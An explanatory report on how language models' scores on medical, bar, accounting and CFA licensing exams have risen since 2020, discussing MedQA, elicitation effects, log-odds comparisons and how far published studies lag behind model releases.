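# How fast AI scores on professional exams rise, and how far published research lags behind

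## Professional exams, model generations and the dates in a study

Since late 2022 researchers have been testing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the exams that doctors, lawyers, accountants and financial analysts take to qualify. In an early study, *Performance of ChatGPT on a Radiology Board-style Examination* (2023), Rajesh Bhayana, a radiologist in Toronto, and two colleagues put 150 board-style questions to ChatGPT between 25 February and 3 March 2023. ChatGPT got 104 right, or 69%, one answer short of the 70% that Canada's Royal College requires. Its developer, OpenAI, released GPT-4 to paying users later that March. By the time the paper came out on 16 May, GPT-4 had answered 81% of the same questions correctly in a follow-up study, according to *ChatGPT Passes Radiology Board Exam* (2023), a press release from the paper's publisher, RSNA.

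Readers of that journal got the update on the same day. Normally they would see only the 69%, and to use it they would have to know what kind of score it was and how old the model was when the paper appeared.

### The exams

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three parts. Step 1 covers basic science. Step 2 CK (clinical knowledge) covers patient care under supervision and, according to USMLE, has 316 multiple-choice questions in a nine-hour day. Step 3, for doctors about to practise on their own, combines multiple-choice questions with 13 or 14 simulated cases. USMLE allows at most 10 or 20 minutes for each case.

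Much of the United States uses the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), coordinated by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), to test prospective lawyers. Half of the score comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects such as contracts and torts. Essays make up another 30%, and performance tests, which are practical drafting exercises, make up the remaining 20%. A language model tested only on the MBE has therefore taken only half of the exam by weight. The UBE is also being replaced. NCBE (2026) reported that ten jurisdictions gave its replacement, the NextGen UBE, in July 2026, while 44 still gave the old exam. The two exams use different scales, and NCBE advises against comparing their scores directly in *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*, so models' scores on the old exam will not carry over to the new one.

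Accountants must pass four sections of the CPA exam: three core sections on auditing, financial accounting, and taxation and regulation, plus one specialist section of their choice. Simulated work tasks count for half the score in every section but one, where they count for 40%, according to AICPA's *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates* (2025). Investment analysts take the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams in order.

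| Exam | Reported scale | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 1 | none since January 2022 | pass or fail only |
| USMLE Step 2 CK | 1–300 | 218 |
| USMLE Step 3 | 1–300 | 200 |
| UBE | 400 points | each jurisdiction sets its own |
| NextGen UBE | 500–750 | 610–620 in most jurisdictions |
| CPA, each section | 0–99 | 75 |
| CFA Level I | 1000–1900 | 1600 |
| CFA Level II | 2000–2900 | 2600 |
| CFA Level III | 3000–3900 | 3600 |

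Pass marks change from time to time. The USMLE's management committee reviews the pass mark for each USMLE exam about every four years, and the Step 2 CK mark of 218 took effect in July 2025, according to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*.

### Percent correct, scaled score, pass mark and percentile

None of the scales in the table is a percentage of correct answers. AI studies usually report that percentage because calculating it requires only an answer key. Examining bodies instead convert the number of correct answers into a scaled score through equating, a statistical procedure that adjusts for the difficulty of each set of questions. NCBE's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* explains, for instance, that if one July's MBE questions are harder than usual, the examiners adjust that July's scaled scores upward. A scaled score therefore represents the same level of performance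 at every sitting, unlike a raw count.

The pass mark is a point on the scaled range, but people often misread it. John Mattar, who directed psychometrics for the CPA exam, told the Journal of Accountancy that some candidates mistake the 75 for a percent correct and others for a percentile.

Examinees typically need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly to pass a USMLE Step, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, though the figure varies by Step and by version of the test. The percentage needed to pass a CFA exam also varies a little between versions, and candidates never learn how many questions they got right, according to CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results*. Researchers who report that a model has passed a CFA level have had to choose the passing threshold themselves.

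A percentile ranks one examinee against a group of others. USMLE (2024) lists a Step 2 CK score of 240 at the 26th percentile for first-time takers from US and Canadian medical schools, meaning 26% of them scored lower. A score of 220, two points above today's pass mark, is at the 4th percentile. Roughly the same performance can therefore be described as "about 60% correct", "a pass" or "near the bottom of the class".

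The choice of comparison group can change a score's percentile just as much. In NCBE's score distributions for 2023, an MBE scaled score of 140.5 was higher than about 74% of February scores but only about 48% of July scores. The gap exists because February examinees are a weaker group, with more people repeating the exam, not because the questions or scaling differ.

### MedQA

Because live USMLE questions are confidential, much of the medical research relies on a substitute. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built the question set MedQA from real and mock licensing exams already available online. Its English part, in the style of the USMLE, has 12,723 questions, with 1,273 in the test set. Many describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7%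 correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026) still includes MedQA.

Answering MedQA questions falls well short of taking the USMLE. MedQA has no case simulations, and its score is the percentage of correct answers, without equating. Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option from every question to stay within fair-use law, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25% on a question that began with five options. More seriously, the questions are fixed and the answers have been public for years, so they may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

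MedQA has no official pass mark. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) took 60% as the human passing score, in line with the USMLE's own rule of thumb, and 87% as expert level. A claim that a model "passed the USMLE" may mean only that it reached 60% on MedQA.

### Models, snapshots and elicitation

A model generation is a major release that replaces a developer's previous main model, as GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5. The newer model is the successor of the older one. The frontier model on a given date is the most capable model publicly available from any developer, so a model can lose that position to a competitor well before its developer releases a successor.

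A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. The snapshot matters because "ChatGPT" is a product name, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reused 728 model labels from an earlier review of medical studies, and 210 of them were "ChatGPT" with no version. Reporting has improved since. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found enough detail to identify the system in 38% of the 2023 records that named a model, and in 74% of those from 2026. They used a lenient standard that accepted an access date or a decoding parameter in place of a version number.

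When a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun a study's test of it, even if the study names the exact snapshot. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone can keep a copy. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) matched 5,242 papers with the retirement dates of the models in them and counted the days from publication to retirement.

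The score also depends on elicitation, which is how the testers set up the model, including the prompt, the reasoning mode, any tools, and the number of attempts. Liévin and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an early model of the GPT-3.5 series, on MedQA. The same model scored 46.0% when they asked for the answer directly and 53.1% when they ran twelve different prompts, half of them with Wikipedia passages added, and took the most common answer. Two sound studies of one snapshot can easily differ by as much as these seven points, and readers who compare studies carelessly can mistake such a difference for a trend.

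### Five dates in the life of a study

Five dates matter for any published test of a model: when the developer releases the model, when researchers test it, when they submit a manuscript, when the journal accepts it, and when the journal puts the article online. The diagram below uses invented but realistic dates, in months from the model's release.

```
Released            Tested         Submitted      Accepted  Online
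month 0             month 4        month 7        month 10  month 12

|---------------------- model age: 12 ----------------------|
                    |--------- publication lag: 8 ----------|
                                   |-- editorial delay: 5 --|
```

Model age is the time from the release of the newest model in the study to the study's publication. Publication lag is the time from testing to publication. Editorial delay is the part of that lag from when the journal receives the manuscript to when the article appears online. It includes the weeks or months that authors spend on revisions.

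The intervals nest, which allows a simple sum:

model age at publication = model age at receipt + editorial delay

In the example, the 7 months before submission and the 5 months after it add up to 12. If the developer releases a successor in month 6, the study is already out of date when it reaches the journal, and even instant peer review would not have prevented that. Gabashvili uses this split to separate ageing before submission from ageing after it.

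By these definitions, Bhayana and colleagues were quick. ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022, so it was about five and a half months old at publication, and the publication lag was under eleven weeks. The median model age in Gabashvili's collection of evaluations is over a year.

Unlike the radiology study, papers often omit testing dates, but release and publication dates are usually easy to find, so large surveys measure model age and seldom publication lag. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measure model age, which they call "evaluation lag", in quarters of a year. The months before submission are also hard to interpret. They may reflect slow data collection, a late decision to use the model, or rejection by another journal, and the published record rarely shows which.

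Model age is also harder to interpret when a study tests several models, because it counts only from the release of the newest. Liévin and colleagues tested InstructGPT in July 2022, the related model Codex that December, and a batch of open models, including Meta's Llama 2, in September 2023. The journal version of their paper appeared on 1 March 2024. Its model age is between seven and eight months, counted from Llama 2's release in July 2023, but its InstructGPT results were by then about 20 months old. Model age therefore understates how old many of the scores in a paper are.

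A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. Its model age is measured up to the day of posting, so the same research can have a lower model age as a preprint than as a journal article.

### Log-odds

Percent correct is awkward for tracking progress because it stops at 100%. If a model gets 90% right, its successors can gain at most ten points, however much better they are. Log-odds stretch the top of the scale. They are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers, p, divided by the share of wrong ones, or ln(p / (1 − p)).

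| Percent correct | Wrong answers per 100 | Right answers per wrong one | Log-odds | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 0.00 | – |
| 70% | 30 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 2.20 | 1.35 |
| 96% | 4 | 24 | 3.18 | 0.98 |

A rise from 90% to 96% is an increase of 0.98 in log-odds, more than a rise from 50% to 70%, because it removes six in every ten of the model's remaining mistakes, as the column of wrong answers shows. A six-point rise from 50% to 56% comes to only 0.24. The rise from 69% with GPT-3.5 to 81% with GPT-4 on the Toronto radiology questions comes to about 0.61.

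Log-odds also stretch noise near the top of the scale. On a test of 150 questions, one extra right answer adds 0.03 to the log-odds of a model at 50% and 0.19 to those of a model at 96%, about seven times as much. A few errors in the answer key also distort the results, because they keep even a perfect model's score below 100%, in the range where each question changes the log-odds most. Log-odds don't correct for guessing either. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on four-option questions, which is −1.10 in log-odds.

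## Scores on medical licensing exams

Since 2020, researchers have evaluated most major language models on the same 1,273 MedQA test questions, which makes MedQA the most convenient record of how scores have risen. The best score rose from 37% in 2020 to 96% in the autumn of 2024 and has barely changed since.

### MedQA scores from 2020 to 2026

Jin and colleagues got their 36.7% with a language model trained on MedQA's practice questions and connected to a search engine over 18 medical textbooks. Later models did better without such training. In December 2022, Liévin and colleagues reached 60.2%, just over the usual pass mark, with OpenAI's Codex. For each question, they showed it five worked examples, had it generate 100 answers and took the most common one. Google's Med-PaLM, a model adapted to medicine, reached 67.2% at about the same time.

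*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) was the first close comparison of two generations of models, published in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts that contained only the question and its options, and required a single-letter answer. Adding five examples to the prompt raised scores by two or three points. Much of the same Microsoft team returned to MedQA in two later papers. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompting method called Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before it answers.

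GPT-5's score comes from *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025). There are two large comparisons for 2026. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in late September, and *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen set-ups of ordinary language models in October.

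| Model | Released | Tested by | Elicitation | MedQA | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2020 | – | Sep 2020 | trained on MedQA, textbook search | 36.7% | −0.55 |
| InstructGPT | early 2022 | Jul 2022 | question only | 46.0% | −0.16 |
| Codex | early 2022 | Dec 2022 | 5 examples, vote of 100 answers | 60.2% | 0.41 |
| Med-PaLM | not public | Dec 2022 | examples with reasoning, vote | 67.2% | 0.72 |
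| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | Mar 2023 | question only | 50.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 | question only | 78.9% | 1.32 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023, limited | 2023 | best of several methods | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 | Medprompt | 90.2% | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 snapshot | Nov 2024 | question only | 84.4% | 1.69 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | Nov 2024 | question only, built-in reasoning | 96.0% | 3.18 |
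| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | built-in reasoning | 95.6% | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | built-in reasoning | 94.7% | 2.87 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | by Oct 2026 | Oct 2026 | built-in reasoning, low effort | 96.9% | 3.43 |

Google reported the two Med-PaLM scores, which Nori and colleagues quote. Models first scored above 60% in December 2022 and above the expert level of 87% eleven months later.

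The widely copied GPT-4 score of 86.1% matches what Nori and colleagues got from GPT-4-base, an internal version that OpenAI had not yet tuned for safety and for following instructions, when they gave it five examples. Liévin and colleagues list the score under "GPT-4", and Nananukul and Kejriwal use it as the 2023 reference for their own models. The public version of GPT-4 scored 81.4% with the same five examples, so measuring progress from 86.1% sets the starting point almost five points too high.

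### The rise per generation and per month

The "question only" rows, all for OpenAI models, allow the fairest comparison because the testers gave the models no help beyond the question. GPT-6.1 Sol can be compared with them too, since Freyer and colleagues gave it no examples or tools.

| Step | Months between releases | Points | Points per month | Log-odds | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
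| InstructGPT to GPT-3.5 | about 8 | +4.8 | 0.6 | +0.19 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 3½ | +28.1 | 8.0 | +1.28 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 17 | +5.5 | 0.3 | +0.37 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 1 | +11.6 | – | +1.49 | – |
| o1-preview to GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | +0.9 | 0.03 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 to o1-preview | 21½ | +45.2 | 2.1 | +3.15 | 0.15 |

Between GPT-3.5 and o1-preview, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 0.15 a month. At that rate, the ratio of right to wrong answers doubles roughly every five months.

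Nearly all of the rise behind that average came in two jumps, with GPT-4 and o1-preview, and scores rose slowly in the year and a half between them. A monthly rate for the second jump would mean little, because OpenAI released o1-preview only a month after the model it is compared with. GPT-4's jump looks by far the larger in percentage points, but o1-preview's is slightly larger in log-odds, because o1-preview made about three quarters fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

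The average also depends on the starting point. Counting from InstructGPT in early 2022 instead of GPT-3.5 lowers it to about 0.11 a month, because that period includes eight months of slow progress. A forecaster with only two of these scores could have estimated very different rates, depending on which two they had.

Other developers' models also improved fast, but at different rates. Google's score rose 19.3 percentage points, or 1.14 in log-odds, from Med-PaLM to Med-PaLM 2, with elaborate prompting both times. That is close to the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Scores for Meta's open models rose more slowly. Liévin and colleagues measured 62.5% for Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, a gain of 0.08 in log-odds per month. The gain is only 0.05 per month with the lower score that Freyer and colleagues measured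 for the same Llama 4 model.

Small models' scores have also risen. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters and can run on hardware a hospital may already own, scored 91.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, higher than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

### How much came from better prompting

Medprompt is the best-documented case of a large gain without a new generation. It has two stages:

1. GPT-4 writes out step-by-step reasoning for each of MedQA's training questions. If the reasoning ends in a wrong answer, the method throws that question away.
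2. For each test question, the method finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt together with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, each time with the options in a different order, and the most common answer counts.

The shuffling matters because models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options, whatever those options contain.

GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt, a gain of 8.8 points or 0.74 in log-odds, which is more than half the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Nori and colleagues attribute 3.4 points to the written-out reasoning and 2.2 points each to the examples and the shuffled votes, but they warn that these shares depend on the order in which they added the parts. Using more examples and votes added only another 0.4 points.

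To check whether they had simply tuned the prompt to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of each of their nine medical question sets until the end. The average score on those questions was 91.3%, slightly higher than the 90.6% on the questions they had been working with.

The 81.4% and 90.2% scores probably come from different snapshots of GPT-4, so some of the 8.8-point gain may be due to the newer snapshot. The 81.4% dates from the original GPT-4 in March 2023, whereas according to the o1-preview study, Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Comparisons within the Medprompt study are safer, assuming it used one snapshot throughout. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with five fixed examples that included expert-written reasoning, 86.9% with reasoning it wrote itself, and 90.2% with the full method. On those figures, prompting alone added at least 6.4 points.

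Much of this help is built into o1-preview, which reasons at length without being asked. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered its score. Part of the jump from GPT-4o to o1-preview therefore comes from a change in elicitation. With a plain prompt, the gap between them is 1.49 in log-odds. Medprompt raises GPT-4o's score to about 92% and halves the gap to roughly 0.74. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running all 1,273 questions at about $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt and about $500 for o1-preview with five votes per question.

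In 2026 tests by Freyer and colleagues, switching off reasoning still lowered the Chinese model Kimi K2.5's score from 94.5% to 85.0%, a difference of 1.11 in log-odds. Raising reasoning from low to high had little effect on three other models, whose scores changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

Llama 4 Maverick's score also differs between papers. It scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests in September 2026 and 83.8% in Freyer and colleagues' tests a few weeks later, though Meta had not changed the model. The most likely explanation is that the first team had it reason step by step, while the second asked for only the answer letter. GPT-4o's scores vary similarly, with 84.4% in the o1-preview study and 88.8% in the GPT-5 study. These gaps are as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

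### Official USMLE practice questions

MedQA is an unofficial collection of questions, so it helps to compare scores on it with scores on official material. Nori and colleagues bought a 376-question Sample Exam and a 2,173-question Self Assessment from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE. The board keeps both behind a paywall, so models are less likely to have seen the questions in training.

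The scores below are for the Sample Exam, with no examples in the prompt. The ChatGPT row comes from an early study by Tiffany Kung and colleagues, who left out questions with images.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55.1% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.3% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| o1-preview | 91.6% | 92.5% | 96.4% |

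The chatbot in Kung and colleagues' study scored around the 60% passing mark, and clearly below it on Step 1, although headlines reported that it had passed the medical boards. GPT-4 cleared the mark by more than 20 points. Over the whole Sample Exam, the score rose from 56.9% with GPT-3.5 to 84.3% with GPT-4, a gain of 1.40 in log-odds. The gain between the same two models on MedQA was 1.28, so the official questions confirm the size of the first jump.

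The Sample Exam and Self Assessment scores give weaker support for the second jump, from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Sample Exam scores rose by only two to three points, compared with nearly twelve on MedQA. Scores on the Step 3 Self Assessment did not rise: GPT-4 scored 81.3%, GPT-4o 80.6% and o1-preview 80.7%. Something about that set seems to limit all three models, possibly missing images. About 14% of the Self Assessment questions refer to an image or chart, which Nori and colleagues' text-only GPT-4 did not receive. It answered 68% of those questions correctly, compared with 86% of the others. Missing images are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because scores on the Step 1 and Step 2 sets kept rising.

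GPT-5 averaged 95.2% across the three Steps in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), 2.9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the same tests.

### Japan's licensing exam

For the o1-preview study, Nori and colleagues also tested the model in Japanese, on 275 questions from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. They used only text questions with a single right answer. Human candidates typically need about 80% to pass.

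GPT-4 Turbo got 87.3% with five examples, GPT-4o got 92.7% without any, and o1-preview got 98.2%, which is five mistakes in 275. Medprompt helped here too, raising GPT-4 Turbo to 92.7%, the same score as GPT-4o with a plain prompt. The gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview is about 1.4 in log-odds, almost the same as on MedQA. This agreement is reassuring because o1-preview could not have seen these questions in training. But with so few mistakes left, two or three lucky answers would change the log-odds a lot.

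The Japanese scores have since levelled off too. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, on the full 2025 and 2026 exams. With reasoning on, they earned between 474 and 481 of the 500 points each year, or about 95–96%. This is lower than o1-preview's 98.2% but doesn't indicate a decline, because the full exams include question types that Nori and colleagues left out. With reasoning off, the models earned 440 to 453 points in 2025 and 456 to 472 in 2026.

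### The ceiling and the harder tests

MedQA became saturated with o1-preview in September 2024, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Nori and colleagues wrote at the time that the model might have reached the highest score the test's flaws allow, because Google researchers had found wrong labels, missing information and ambiguous wording in some questions.

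GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 questions correctly and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,232. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 95.75% to 97.68%, which includes the 96.0% that o1-preview scored two years earlier. In log-odds, the interval is about 0.6 wide, more than twice the apparent gain of 0.25 since o1-preview. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly lower than o1-preview, but this doesn't show that they know less medicine.

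MedQA's practical maximum score is probably between today's 97% and 99%, which leaves very little room to measure further improvement. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong, and found 12 in MedQA, just under 1% of the test. Across their four question sets there were 107 such questions, and on 94 of them at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107. However, models can make the same mistake, and no doctor ruled on these cases.

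Models kept improving on harder tests after their MedQA scores levelled off. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* reports that GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-4o on the USMLE questions, a gain of 0.50 in log-odds. On two harder sets of reasoning questions, scores rose from 30.6% to 57.0% and from 40.7% to 70.0%, gains of 1.10 and 1.22 in log-odds. Converting scores to log-odds therefore only partly corrects for a test's ceiling. It gives more weight to gains near 100%, but it cannot capture progress on questions that the test does not include.

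*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) gives a longer comparison on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult diagnostic cases. GPT-6 Sol got 82.4% of them right, and OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, got 61.9%. The gain is about 1.06 in log-odds, or roughly 0.05 per month between the two models. This rate is approximate because the o1 score covers all 1,113 cases and the GPT-6 Sol score covers only the 915 public ones, but it is still several times the rate on MedQA over the same period.

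Evaluators have also moved away from exam questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests built on published hospital cases, in which a model must propose diagnoses or plan a patient's care. On five care-planning cases, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which coordinates several AI roles and ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 85.5% of the difficult published cases it was tested on. Practising doctors solved about 20%, though they had to work without their usual tools.

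By early 2026, models had also passed most of these clinical reasoning tests, according to Stanford HAI. They had more room to improve on tests of agents, which have to carry out tasks instead of answering questions. MedAgentBench gives a model 300 tasks in a simulated electronic health record system, and the best model in the AI Index completed 69.7% of them.

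## Scores on bar, accounting and finance exams

Medical exam questions are mostly multiple choice and rarely need much arithmetic. The bar exam also requires essays, accounting exams require calculations from financial records, and the CFA exams require both. GPT-3.5 failed all three kinds of exam. GPT-4 passed the bar exam and, with some help, the accounting exams and the first two CFA levels.

### The bar exam

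Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, in December 2022 and reported the results in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*. They used text-davinci-003, the version OpenAI then sold to developers, and an official practice exam from NCBE. They tried seven types of prompt and ran 107 sample exams in all. With the best prompt, which asked the model to rank its top three answers, its first choice was right 50.3% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and a pass usually takes around 60%.

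| Subject | GPT-3.5, first choice | GPT-3.5, first or second choice | Average examinee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 63% | 84% | 65% |
| Torts | 62% | 72% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 52% | 63% | 59% |
| Constitutional law | 49% | 67% | 72% |
| Real property | 45% | 72% | 65% |
| Contracts | 45% | 77% | 70% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 35% | 62% | 71% |
| All subjects | 50% | 71% | 68% |

The model nearly matched human examinees in evidence but trailed them by 36 points in criminal law. When its first choice was wrong, its second was often right, especially in contracts. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model knew more law than its score reflected, and that the deliberately confusing wording of the questions contributed to its errors. They thought a model might pass within 18 months, and one did in less than three months.

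Katz, Bommarito and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the whole Uniform Bar Exam, including the essays and performance tests, in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). They released the results on 14 March 2023 as part of the GPT-4 launch, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*. GPT-4 got nearly 76% on the multiple-choice section (MBE) and beat the average examinee in five of its seven subjects. GPT-3.5 had scored 50.3% on the MBE, so the gain in log-odds was about 1.1, a little less than the gain of 1.28 on MedQA.

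GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400 on the bar exam, averaging 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts, according to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The paper puts the pass mark at 266 in Illinois and 273 in Arizona, the highest in the country.

The MBE half of that total is more trustworthy than the written half because anyone with the answer key can check it. Katz and his co-authors graded the essays and performance tests themselves, and two of the four worked for Casetext, a legal technology company. Still, a stricter grader would have had to take off more than 24 points to fail GPT-4 in Arizona.

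Illinois Tech also describes a rise from 0% with GPT-2 to nearly 76% with GPT-4 in about four years. The 0% is a poor starting point for a trend because it is lower than guessing would give, and it mostly means that GPT-2 couldn't follow the instructions.

Later research on the MBE has not always used stronger models. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) covers extra training for Meta's open Llama models and discusses GPT-4's two-year-old result as the main earlier work. None of these bar studies tested a reasoning model such as o1 or GPT-5.

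### OpenAI's table of exam results

The best-known comparison of the two generations is OpenAI's own. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a table of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores on a long list of academic and professional exams. These are a few of its rows:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 149 | 163 |
| GRE Writing (graduate school entrance) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
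| AP English Language (for high-school students) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AP English Literature (for high-school students) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

OpenAI tested both models in the table the same way, which avoids the differences in elicitation that blur comparisons between papers. It chose its prompts on a separate set of exams. It also ran each exam a second time without the questions that GPT-4 had seen in training, and reported the lower of the two scores. However, OpenAI was testing its own product at launch.

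The bar result is best known as a rise from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th, although other researchers dispute the second figure. The scaled scores are safer to use. They rose from 213, more than 50 points below the Illinois pass mark, to 298, which is 32 points above it.

Scores hardly moved on exams that depend largely on essays about language and literature or on general argument. GPT-4 may still have written better than GPT-3.5, because AP exams have only five possible scores and a model can improve a good deal without reaching the next one. But a forecaster who had looked at only one exam would have expected gains everywhere if it was the bar exam and none if it was AP English.

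### CPA and other accounting exams

Arithmetic made the biggest difference in accounting. In *GPT as Knowledge Worker*, Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-003 two tests in January 2023. One was an official 40-question sample of the CPA exam's taxation and regulation section, in which 24 questions ask for an amount of money. The model answered 14.4% of the questions correctly. It averaged only 6–9% on the questions asking for an amount, depending on the prompt, and did little better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

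For the other test, the researchers wrote 208 multiple-choice questions covering all four sections the exam then had. The same model got 57.6% with the best prompt, ranging from 51% in financial accounting to 70% in the section on business. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, got about 30%. The 57.6% does not count as a pass or a near miss, because the questions required no calculations and left out the exam's two highest skill levels.

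Journalists at the magazine Accounting Today got similar results when they ran ChatGPT through a practice CPA exam on 13 April 2023. It failed all four sections, with scores from 35% to 48%, according to Financial Planning's *We had ChatGPT take the CPA exam — and it failed*.

In *Is it All Hype?* (2023), Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on practice questions for the CPA exam and the certification exams for management accountants, internal auditors and tax agents. They first put ten worked questions in GPT-4's prompt, then also had it write out its reasoning and let it use a calculator and search the web.

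| Set-up | Average score | Points added | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question only | 53.1% | – | – |
| GPT-4, question only | 69.6% | 16.5 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 76.2% | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 with examples, reasoning and tools | 85.1% | 8.9 | 0.58 |

The examples, reasoning and tools together added 15.5 points, almost as much as the new model did, and more when measured in log-odds. Without them, GPT-4 passed only five of the twelve exam sections, including all three for internal auditors. With examples it also passed both sections for management accountants, and with tools it passed all twelve.

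Eulerich and colleagues added the calculator, reasoning and web search together in the last step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the calculator alone. They think the calculator was a major reason. This fits the detailed results, in which the last step helped far more on CPA questions that require applying knowledge than on those that only require remembering it.

In *Latest Version of ChatGPT Passed a Practice CPA Exam* (23 May 2023), Steinhardt reports that GPT-4 scored 91.5% in auditing, 85.7% in business, 82% in regulation and 78% in financial accounting. He attributes the scores to a recent academic paper, very probably this one. GPT-4 must have had help to reach them, since it did not pass every CPA section on its own.

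Even in their final set-up, Eulerich and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and they left out any with tables or graphics. They therefore did not test the simulated work tasks, which resemble the questions that GPT-3.5 failed badly in January. The regulation score rose from 14.4% to 82%, but the two results come from quite different tests.

### CFA exams

In *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on five mock exams for CFA Level I and two for Level II. Every question has three options. Level I questions stand alone, while Level II questions are based on long case descriptions, often with tables, which make the prompts about ten times as long.

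With only the question in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on Level I and 46.6% on Level II, and GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 57.4%. The researchers set their own pass marks of 70% overall and 60% in each topic for Level I, and 60% overall and 50% in each topic for Level II. ChatGPT failed both levels. GPT-4 passed Level I, but it passed Level II only when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it scored at most 61.4%.

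On Level I, asking the models to reason before answering raised GPT-4's score by less than a point and slightly lowered ChatGPT's. Longer reasoning gave GPT-4 more chances to make mistakes. On the questions it got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first, half of the errors came from gaps in its knowledge and 29% from miscalculation.

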